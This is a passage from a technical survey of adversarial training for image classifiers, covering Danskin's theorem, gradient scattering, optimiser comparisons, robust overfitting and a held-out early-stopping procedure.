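When δ is recomputed for each update, w soon settles into alternating between −0.1 and 0.2. The gradient has size 1 however close w is to 0, so every step is still 0.3 long near the minimum and overshoots it. The two losses in the cycle add up to the step size, so steps of 0.03 would cut the error to a tenth. Steps that shrink as 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.075 and so on bring w within 0.01 of zero after eight updates.

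With δ frozen at +1, the recorded loss falls at every update, from 0.5 to −1, while the true worst-case loss ends at twice its starting value. A model trained on stale adversarial examples can therefore become less robust even as its recorded loss improves.

Each weight of a linear classifier behaves much like w. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attack can reduce the margin by ε|wᵢ| by changing coordinate i. When wᵢ changes sign, the worst-case change to that coordinate jumps from one end of its range to the other. Such jumps are probably common, because training against this attack pushes many weights towards zero, as the Lasso does.

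A different problem arises when the attacker moves only a little at a time, as in gradient descent-ascent, where each side takes one small step from wherever it last stopped. Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, note that this method fails to converge even in games as simple as this one. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, ran a similar game with one weight on each side, and the weights circled the solution without reaching it. When they restarted the maximising side near zero and gave it ten steps before every update, the other weight moved steadily to the right value. PGD training also restarts the attacker, beginning each attack at a new random point. Free adversarial training loses some of this protection because it carries δ over between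 updates, and so do attackers that learn alongside a language model.

### What Danskin's theorem allows

Danskin's theorem gives the exact conditions under which the training loop may treat δ as a constant when it computes the weight gradient. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example and φ(θ) for its maximum over S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists everywhere and varies continuously with both θ and δ. If the weights move in a direction h, the maximum then changes at the rate

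φ′(θ; h) = max over the worst δ of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ)

where "the worst δ" includes every perturbation that ties for the highest loss. If there is only one, φ has an ordinary gradient at θ, equal to the gradient of g at that perturbation.

A small change in the weights shifts the worst perturbation, but near a maximum a small shift barely changes the loss. The developer can therefore ignore the shift when computing the gradient and doesn't have to differentiate through the steps of the attack.

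Neural networks break these conditions in several ways. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so their gradient jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that this hardly matters, because a unit's input is almost never exactly zero during training.

The attack also finds only a local maximum. For this case, Mądry and colleagues applied the theorem to a smaller set around the maximum that PGD had found. The weight update then lowers the loss at that adversarial example, but the loss may be higher elsewhere in S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem doesn't strictly apply for this reason, and relies on the good results in practice. A more general form of the theorem covers networks with ReLU units, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023)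 notes that it still needs a truly optimal δ, and that a wrong one can give a zero gradient and stall training. In the game above, an attack that returned δ = 0 at w = 0.5 would give a gradient of 0, so w would stay at 0.5, with a worst-case loss of 0.5.

### When two attacks tie

Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary of the theorem that if the gradient at any worst perturbation is nonzero, a small step against it lowers the worst-case loss φ. Their proof shows that φ rises along the gradient, and they conclude that it falls in the opposite direction. That follows if there is a single worst perturbation, but if several tie, φ can rise in both directions, as |w| does at w = 0.

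*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary, in which a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example increases the robust loss, whatever the learning rate.

A version of the game with two weights, u and v, shows how a step against the gradient at a worst-case input can raise the worst-case loss even when another direction would lower it. Let the loss be 2uδ + v, so the worst-case loss is 2|u| + v. At u = 0, every δ gives the same loss. If the attack returns δ = +1, the gradient is (2, 1), and a step of size η moves u to −2η and v to v − η. The worst-case loss becomes 4η + v − η, an increase of 3η however small the step. If the attack returns δ = −1, the gradient is (−2, 1) and the worst-case loss rises by the same amount. The average of the two gradients is (0, 1), and a step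 against it lowers the worst-case loss by η.

Latorre and colleagues built Danskin's Descent Direction on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as collecting several adversarial examples for the same input and looking for the weighted combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent.

Exact ties must be rare in a network with millions of weights, but near-ties have the same effect unless the step is very small. At u = 0.01, there is a single worst perturbation and the theorem holds, but a step of 0.1 still raises the worst-case loss from v + 0.02 to v + 0.28. Only steps below about 0.013 lower it.

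Mądry and colleagues defended their approach by noting that the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply whenever they reduced the step size. The one-weight game predicts such drops, but they are weak evidence for it, because smaller steps also average out the noise from sampling batches in ordinary training. The practical case against PGD training is weaker still, since Latorre and colleagues report that it performs better than their own method on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals, and that current theory can't explain why.

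### Gradients that jump between nearby weights

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved that the jump in the one-weight game is a general feature of adversarial training. For any two settings of the weights,

‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

A measures how quickly the loss's weight gradient changes as the weights change, and B measures how quickly it changes as the input changes. In ordinary training ε is zero, so nearby weights have nearly the same gradient. With an attacker, the second term remains even when the two sets of weights are very close, and it grows with ε. In the one-weight game, A is 0 and both B and ε are 1, so the bound is 2, which equals the actual jump from −1 to +1. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

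They illustrate it with one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)), which a developer can reduce by making θ more negative. The attacker can move x anywhere from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The loss is highest at x = 1 + ε if θ is positive and at x = 1 − ε if θ is negative. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 is x/2, so the worst-case loss has the following slopes.

| ε | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 |
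|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

With ε = 0.6, gradient descent still moves θ in the right direction from just below zero, but at 0.4 times the speed of ordinary training. With ε = 1.2, it moves θ back to 0 from either side, and at θ = 0 the model gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens to any linear classifier once ε is large enough.

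The proof doesn't carry over to deep networks, but these usually start with weights close to zero. Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a large ε, training had trouble leaving the region where it started and sometimes ended with a constant classifier. The tiny MNIST networks that predicted one digit for every image may have failed partly for this reason, as well as for lack of capacity.

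Gradient scattering also slows the end of training. In ordinary training, gradients shrink as the model approaches a minimum, so its steps get shorter even at a fixed learning rate. For adversarial training, Liu and colleagues could prove only that very large gradients become unlikely. In a long run with a suitable fixed step size, the chance of a gradient larger than γεB is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), for any γ of at least 2. This bound is one in three for γ = 4 and about 5% for γ = 10. In their experiments with a large ε, gradients stayed large in the final stage of training. The minima were also sharper, meaning that small changes to the weights raised the loss more.

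A related problem is that gradients are larger in adversarial training than in ordinary training and vary more from batch to batch, as Dabouei and colleagues (2022) measured in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*. The usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, updates the model using a running sum of recent gradients, and how fast it converges depends heavily on the variance of those gradients. A few inputs with very large gradients can dominate a batch. If three inputs have gradients of 1 and a fourth has −9, the average is −1.5, so the update follows the fourth input and goes against the other three. Dabouei and colleagues proposed an optimiser, ENGM, that regulates how much each input contributes to the average, and proved that its convergence rate doesn't depend on the variance.

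### Starting with weaker attacks

If a strong attack can trap a model near its starting point, weaker attacks early in training should help. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, a paper first presented in 2019, tested this by changing how thoroughly the attack searches. They needed a measure of how close an attack has come to a maximum, and for an ℓ∞ limit they used

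ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked image. This is the extra loss that the best allowed move would bring if the loss were linear, and it is zero when the attack has nothing left to gain from the gradient. For example, take two pixels with ε = 8, δ = (8, 3) and g = (0.02, −0.01) per brightness level. The measure is 0.24 − 0.13 = 0.11. The first pixel is already at its best value, but the second should be at −8, and moving it there by 11 levels would add 0.11 to the loss.

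Wang and colleagues found that well-converged attacks matter late in training but are unnecessary early on, when they can make the final model less robust. Their schedule therefore starts with loosely converged attacks and requires closer convergence as training proceeds, which significantly improved robustness. Loosely converged attacks take fewer steps, so the schedule can also save computation in the early epochs.

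Liu and colleagues instead varied ε with periodic adversarial scheduling, which starts with a warm-up at small ε and then raises and lowers it in cycles. This gave better robust accuracy than a constant ε with no extra computation, and the results depended much less on the learning rate. One schedule weakens the attack's search and the other shrinks the perturbation set. Because both help, it is more likely that early attack strength is the real problem.

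### Maximising the loss is not maximising errors

The attack can also maximize the wrong quantity. Developers care about how many inputs a model gets wrong, but that count changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so both the attacker and the defender use cross-entropy instead. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) accepts cross-entropy for the defender but rejects it for the attacker. Lowering cross-entropy far enough eliminates errors, but raising it doesn't necessarily produce one, as these two possible changes to an image in a three-class problem show.

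| Change | Probability of the correct class | First wrong class | Second wrong class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Right |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Wrong |

Suppose an attack can produce either of two images, A, which the model classifies correctly, or B, which it misclassifies. If A has the higher cross-entropy, an attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses A. The model then trains on A and not on B, even though only B is a real adversarial example.

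Robey and colleagues conclude that the usual formulation voids all guarantees about the trained model's robustness. This conclusion is a little too strong for inputs with a low worst-case loss. If the true maximum of the cross-entropy is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability under every allowed change, so the prediction stays correct. Above that value, the cross-entropy can't be used to tell whether an error exists.

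"Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game" proposes giving the attacker and the defender different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, and the defender minimises cross-entropy on the resulting images. The paper's algorithm, BETA, attacks towards each wrong class separately and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. It matched and sometimes beat the best existing attacks, and models trained with it did not suffer robust overfitting, in which robustness on new data falls late in training.

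The mismatch is a flaw in the theory, but correcting it has not clearly made models much more robust. Robey and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training, and Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), calls the results on CIFAR-10 competitive. Gowal and colleagues had also found no gain from training against a margin-loss attack under their strongest tests.

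### What convergence proofs assume

Most convergence proofs simplify the attacker's problem. Nouiehed and colleagues looked for a point where, to within a tolerance τ, neither side can gain by a small move along its gradient. If the attacker's objective is concave, so that it has no separate peaks, their method needs on the order of τ^−3.5 gradient computations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance then takes about 11 times as much work. If the objective meets a different condition, which rules out getting stuck at a lower peak, the number falls to about τ^−2, but that result requires attacks to have no size limit. Without such conditions, there may not be even a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain by any small move, and finding one is NP-hard.

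The loss inside a real perturbation set isn't concave, because it has the many separate peaks that Mądry and colleagues found with PGD.

Nouiehed and colleagues use a slightly different form of the one-weight game to show that the worst-case loss can have a kink even when the inner problem is concave. They remedy this by subtracting a small penalty on the attacker's move, which weakens the attacker near the kink. With the attacker's objective changed to wδ − 0.15δ², the best δ is w/0.3 when |w| is at most 0.3. Starting from 0.5 with the same learning rate of 0.3, w now goes to 0.2 and then to 0, where it stays.

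To apply the method to MNIST, they replaced the inner problem with ten targeted attacks, one towards each digit, and trained on a weighted mixture of the losses. With ε = 0.4 in both training and testing, their network had 94.22% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 98.20% clean accuracy, compared with 94.11% and 97.21% for a TRADES network.

*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) analysed YOPO, a training method that reduces computation. For each attack, YOPO makes m full backward passes and follows each with n quick updates of the perturbation. These updates recompute only the first layer's gradient and reuse the old gradients for all later layers. The proof requires that the activation functions be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and that the attacker's loss have a single, clearly curved peak. Wang, Ma and colleagues had made the same assumption about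 the peak.

Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weight updates, so four times as many updates halve it. The second comes from imperfect attacks, and longer training doesn't reduce it. Part of it falls as the attack takes more steps, but another part grows with (n − 1)² because the reused gradients become outdated. For a fixed number of backward passes, too many quick updates can therefore make training worse, which an experiment by Seidman and colleagues supported.

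Fiez and colleagues avoid assuming a single peak by minimising the loss that a particular attack algorithm reaches, rather than the true maximum. They also differentiate through the attack's steps. By Danskin's theorem, this would be unnecessary if the attack found the exact, unique maximum, but real attacks stop short of it. They proved that training then makes almost steady progress and can't cycle, and that it reaches an approximately stationary point, within tolerance τ, after about τ^−4 gradient computations.

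This guarantee doesn't cover PGD, because projection makes an attack's output change too abruptly as the weights change. The constants in the bound can also grow exponentially with the number of attack steps, although Fiez and colleagues didn't see this growth in practice. In a small test on MNIST, with ten attack steps and no projection, training by differentiating through the attack gave better robustness than training with the standard gradient.

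Other proofs keep the attacker but simplify the data and the network. In one such setting, *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that after an initial phase, the adversarial training loss falls towards zero roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of further updates, so halving the loss takes about twice as many updates. The result applies only to the training examples, and the loss on new images can behave very differently.

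### Learning rates and optimisers

When gradients don't shrink, practitioners usually shrink the learning rate instead. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a typical schedule. They trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth of its initial value after a third of the run, and to a hundredth after two thirds. On their smallest network, robust accuracy under SGD swung widely during the first 35 epochs, roughly the period before the first cut.

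The study mainly compared optimisers. SGD with momentum applies the accumulated gradient as it is. AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, rescales each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser used for large language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the update equally strong in every direction, so a few directions can't dominate it. If the accumulated gradient has strength 4 in one direction and 0.1 in another, SGD moves 40 times as far in the first direction, while Muon moves equally far in both.

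Yan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 10-step Auto-PGD, choosing an ℓ∞ or an ℓ1 attack for each batch. They tested against a union of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, counting an image as robust only if the model resisted every one. A ResNet-18 trained with Muon reached about 40–44% robust accuracy by epochs 10 to 15, compared with 25–35% for SGD and 30–38% for AdamW. They estimate that Muon reaches SGD's level in about a third of the training time.

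The lead disappeared later in training, when Muon and SGD both levelled off near 40%. The table lists robust accuracy against the union for each run's best checkpoint, followed by its last.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.37%, 35.07% | 36.53%, 32.38% | 39.27%, 37.83% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 37.74%, 31.36% | 37.15%, 34.99% | 37.89%, 37.09% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 36.51%, 33.26% | 34.65%, 34.63% | 39.15%, 11.10% |
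| Vision transformer, base size | 29.62%, 24.80% | 12.02%, 13.53% | 27.03%, 19.15% |
| Vision transformer, large size | 32.50%, 26.64% | 11.23%, 10.59% | 28.18%, 21.64% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 20.17%, 7.76% | 2.49%, 6.35% | 16.21%, 2.50% |

Muon's best checkpoint on the ResNet-18 scored lower than its early figure of 40–44%. The early figures probably come from the small validation set that Yan and colleagues used to choose checkpoints, since they used the full test set only for the final scores.

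The learning rates make the comparison harder to interpret. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues report a single initial learning rate of 1.0, which is unlikely to suit three such different optimisers equally well. Part of Muon's early lead may come from SGD taking steps that were too large, as in the one-weight game. On ImageNet, Muon and AdamW needed a learning rate of 0.0001 while SGD could use 1.0, and they think more tuning might improve Muon's result there.

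AdamW did worst in almost every row and nearly failed on the transformers, where the base-size model had only 27% clean accuracy at its best checkpoint, compared with 66% under SGD. This may be partly because AdamW leads each layer's weights to amplify some directions much more than others. Yan and colleagues measured the ratio of the strongest amplification to the weakest in each layer of the ResNet-18. The average ratio stayed near 5 under Muon and was similar under SGD, but rose to about 50 under AdamW within 30 epochs.

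They also proved an upper limit on how large Muon can make a layer's weights. With their settings the limit is about 2,200, but the measured values stayed between about 1 and 55 for all three optimisers, so the limit is too loose to explain the differences in robustness.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) outperformed Muon in the study. It perturbs the weights before each update to steer training towards regions where the loss stays low nearby, which directly addresses the sharp minima that Liu and colleagues found. On the WideResNet-34-10, SAM reached 40.64% against the union, and 40.52% at the last checkpoint. It needs a second forward and backward pass for each weight update, but the attack already accounts for most of the computation. In the one run for which Yan and colleagues compare times, SAM took only 12% longer than Muon.

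## Deciding when to stop

In most of the runs by Yan and colleagues, the best checkpoint was clearly more robust than the last one. This pattern is called robust overfitting. Past a certain point in training, robust accuracy on new images drops while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. Ordinary image classifiers rarely have this problem, because their accuracy on new images usually keeps rising or levels off even after they fit the training set almost perfectly. Developers can therefore train them for a fixed number of epochs and keep the final weights. In adversarial training, keeping the final weights can lose more robustness than a better training method adds.

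### What happens after the first learning-rate cut

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide network, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error on the test set, measured with 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255, dropped to 43.2% just after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The loss on the training images fell throughout, so a developer who used it to choose a checkpoint would have kept one of the worst since the first cut.

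The training loss doesn't reveal the problem because the network sees the same photographs in every epoch. It can learn the right answer for attacked versions of those photographs without learning anything that helps with new ones. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. In the same run, clean error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% while robust error rose by 8 points.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

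| Dataset and limit | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error at best robust checkpoint | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

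The ImageNet row comes from a released model that Rice and colleagues trained further at a low learning rate. Its robust error fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose to 85.5%. The final figure is an average over five epochs with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so robust error clearly rose, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting, though Pan found it just as hard to see in the training loss. A developer can detect it by running a stronger attack on the training images. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, but only on images outside the training set.

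Gentler learning-rate schedules don't prevent robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried lowering the rate in many small steps, linearly, and along a cosine curve, and also tried a cycle that raises the rate and then lowers it. All of these schedules led to robust overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse than the best one from the schedule with a single sharp cut. A short run can end near peak robustness if the developer chooses its length well. With random-start FGSM, 50 epochs of the cyclic schedule ended at 53.2% robust error, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). Fewer epochs left the network undertrained, and more led to overfitting.

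### Early stopping compared with better methods

Zhang and colleagues' published code for TRADES stopped training one epoch after the first learning-rate cut. They reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%. Plain PGD training, with the same network and the same 20-step test attack, reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint. Under the slightly stronger attack that Rice and colleagues used elsewhere, robust error was 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES.

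*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the best checkpoints from TRADES and PGD training under AutoAttack. TRADES led by 0.6 points of robust accuracy on a ResNet-18 and by 0.8 on a wide network. Early stopping therefore probably accounts for much of the nine-point difference between the original TRADES and PGD networks on RobustBench.

In these comparisons, the best checkpoint is the one with the best score on the test set, which makes that score look slightly too good. To avoid this, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those. For a ResNet-18, that checkpoint had 46.9% robust error on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

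They then tested whether standard remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. Two of the remedies penalise large weights. Cutout blanks out a square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last row of the table is for training with 500,000 extra photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled.

| Method, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Robust error, best | Robust error, final |
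|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% (chosen checkpoint) |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

None of these remedies beat early stopping when used without it. Stronger penalties prevented overfitting, but only by making the network worse on both training and test images. The only large improvement came from combining extra images with early stopping, which lowered robust error to 40.2%. With the extra images, robust error didn't rise steadily late in training, but it varied by almost 10 points between epochs, so the developer still had to choose a good epoch.

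Larger networks are more robust, but they also overfit. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their wide network, its best robust error fell from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final robust error fell from 51.4% to 48.8%. The wider network's robust error still rose 7 points from its best value to the end of training.

### Memorised labels and hard images

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives one reason why memorising training images can hurt robustness more than accuracy. In its experiments with deliberately mislabelled training images, error under PGD rose much faster than clean error as the share of wrong labels grew. This is probably because a network fits a wrong label by giving the wrong answer in a small region around the mislabelled image. Few new images fall inside that region, but an attacker can push nearby images into it.

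CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so this explanation needs another source of them. Dong, Liu and Shang argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) that the attack itself is one. It can make an image more ambiguous, like the half-horse, half-dog image that Bartoldson and colleagues show, but the image keeps its original label. Suppose an attack makes 100 similar cat images so ambiguous that each should have only a 90% probability of being a cat. Keeping the label "cat" on all 100 has the same effect as about 10 wrong labels.

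To test this, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained an ordinary classifier on the resulting images without updating them. With ε = 16/255, its test error rose late in training. This didn't happen with the original images or with images that had far larger random noise. Random noise makes a picture harder to recognise but doesn't push it towards another class. So overfitting can occur even when the attack doesn't respond to the model.

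Other researchers trace robust overfitting to images that are hard to learn. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares PGD training on three sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training on the easiest images produced no robust overfitting. Training on random images produced it, and training on the hardest images made it more severe.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, 2026) tracked easy and hard images through a single training run. Robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images started to rise after the learning-rate cut, just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall. Accuracy on the easiest images didn't change. They also proved that, for a simple linear classifier, an attack increases the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones. With logistic loss, an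 example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If an attack lowers the margin by 1, this quantity rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard example with a margin of 1, and from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy one with a margin of 5.

Lee and Chung tested the idea by replacing up to 20% of the training images that all their ResNet-18 models could classify robustly with images that none of them could. As they replaced more images, the gap between robust accuracy on the training and test sets widened.

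*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that images with a small loss cause robust overfitting. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues define difficulty by a network's mistakes over a whole training run, whereas an image's loss changes during training. Even a hard image has a small loss once the network has memorised it.

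### Sharp minima

Several studies found that the loss landscape becomes much sharper during robust overfitting. If sharpness causes the overfitting, methods that favour flat regions should prevent it, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does. When Yan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, its robust accuracy fell from 44.11% at the best checkpoint to 37.23% at the last with SGD, but went from 46.08% to 46.20% with SAM.

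This result doesn't separate the effects of sharpness and memorisation, because methods that flatten the landscape also limit how closely a network can fit its training images. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports the average probability that a ResNet-18 gave to the correct class of its training images. In ordinary adversarial training, this average rose to at least 0.5 after the first learning-rate cut. With a method that perturbs the weights to raise the loss on low-loss images, it was only about 0.4 at epoch 200. Sharpness may therefore be a symptom of memorisation rather than a separate cause.

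### An attack that becomes too weak

Wang and colleagues explain why overfitting often begins when the learning rate is cut. At a high learning rate, weight updates are too coarse to fit the fine patterns that the attack adds to each image. After the cut, smaller updates can fit those patterns, and attacks of the same strength no longer make the network misclassify its training images.

In their experiments, robust accuracy stayed level without a cut in the learning rate, and overfitting began whenever they made one. Larger cuts made the overfitting worse. They also collected the attacked training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. The later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without a cut, but most of them after a cut, even though robust accuracy on the test set was then falling.

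The explanation also predicts that if the network mistakes one class for another on training images before the learning rate is cut, it should make the reverse mistake on test images afterwards. Suppose the attack adds a dog-like texture to a photograph of a cat, and the network memorises the answer "cat". The network now partly associates that texture with cats, so an attacker may be able to make it misread a dog as a cat by adding more dog-like texture. Wang and colleagues found the predicted correlation, and it was almost absent when they left the learning rate unchanged.

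Overfitting can also start without a cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues saw it before the first cut, probably because they started with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Dong and colleagues saw it at a fixed learning rate in much longer runs. Their wide network's robust error fell again after about 1,000 epochs, but few developers could train for that long.

Wang and colleagues found little or no overfitting with weak attacks (small ε), the most at an ε of about 10/255, and less again above that. They argue that a weak attack adds few patterns to memorise, while a very strong one adds patterns that the network can't fit even after the learning rate is cut.

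### Loss of features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* instead proposes that the network loses features shared by several classes, such as wheels, which both cars and trucks have. Wheels help the network distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the car's score for "truck", which keeps the training loss above zero.

Suppose a photograph of a car gets a score of 3 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "frog", and the wheels contribute 1 point to each vehicle score. The cross-entropy loss is 0.17. If the network stops using the wheels and gets all 3 points for "car" from features that only cars have, the truck score falls to 0 and the loss falls to 0.09. Late in training, the network can therefore lower its loss by no longer using a feature that helps with new images.

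The study tested this by scoring how much the network relies on the same features for different classes when it classifies attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the score and robust accuracy rose and fell together.

| Training ε | Score, epoch 10 | Score, best checkpoint | Score, last checkpoint | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
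| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At larger ε, the network learned fewer shared features and so had fewer to lose, which fits the milder overfitting there. But the score is only correlated with the decline. Memorising individual images might itself make a network stop using shared features, and the experiments don't rule this out.

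Memorisation has the best support of the four explanations, because when researchers changed the training images, the amount of overfitting changed as predicted. The learning-rate experiments explain when memorisation usually starts. Sharpness and the loss of shared features may be effects of memorisation.

### Remedies that allow longer training

Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights as the final model. Adversarial weight perturbation shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. Like SAM, it favours flat regions of the loss surface.

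Other remedies soften the labels by spreading some of the probability across other classes instead of putting it all on one. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes temporal ensembling, which keeps an average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it. Distillation uses the class probabilities from a second network, called the teacher, as targets. Lee and colleagues soften the labels more for harder images.

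Wang and colleagues' method, ReBAT, uses a smaller learning-rate cut and penalises differences between the outputs of the current network and the averaged one. The table gives the robust accuracy they measured under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs. They chose the best checkpoint using validation images, so the last checkpoint can score slightly higher on the test set.

| Method | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, last | WideResNet-34-10, best | WideResNet-34-10, last |
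|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51% | 42.31% | 51.94% | 45.87% |
| Weight averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% | 52.65% | 46.34% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.12% | 49.09% | 52.88% | 50.56% |
| Weight averaging with distillation | 49.82% | 49.37% | 53.59% | 53.55% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.09% | 49.85% | 53.32% | 53.38% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% | 54.78% | 54.80% |

Weight averaging raises the peak but does little to prevent the decline, because the average eventually consists of overfitted weights. Adversarial weight perturbation and ReBAT almost eliminate the decline on CIFAR-10. When ReBAT was combined with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, its final robust accuracy on the ResNet-18 rose from 50.22% after 200 epochs to 51.32% after 500. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, ReBAT still lost 0.75 points after its best checkpoint.

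Wang and colleagues also tried strengthening the attack after the learning-rate cut. Raising ε from 8/255 to 12/255 reduced overfitting and improved robust accuracy, but raising it to 16/255 made robustness worse. A version of ReBAT with a stronger attack gained 0.4 points of robust accuracy on the ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint but lost about 3 points of clean accuracy.

How well distillation works depends on the teacher. Lee and Chung compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods. With a teacher that was confident about the images the student couldn't learn, the student's robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 points from its peak. With a teacher that was uncertain about those images, it fell by only 0.53 points. A confident teacher gives nearly the same target as the original label, so the student again has to memorise these images.

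Generated images should also reduce overfitting, because a network that sees each image only a few times has less opportunity to memorise it. The best evidence is indirect, because it comes from real images. When Rice and colleagues trained with 500,000 of them, the steady decline disappeared but the large swings between epochs remained.

With the best of these remedies, a developer who keeps the last checkpoint may lose only a fraction of a point. But this is hard to know in advance for a new dataset or network, and checking takes little effort. Yan and colleagues still recommend early stopping based on robust validation accuracy.

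### A stopping procedure

1. Before training, set aside at least 1,000 randomly chosen training images. Do not train the model on them, or any image generator that supplies its training data. Keep the test set for the final evaluation.
2. After each epoch, attack the held-out images with 10 to 20 steps of PGD, at the ε that the finished model has to withstand. Compute a new attack for each checkpoint.
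3. Record robust and clean accuracy on these images, and save the checkpoint.
4. Continue past the first learning-rate cut, even if robust accuracy has levelled off before it. Stop once robust accuracy has gone about 20 epochs after the cut without a new best.
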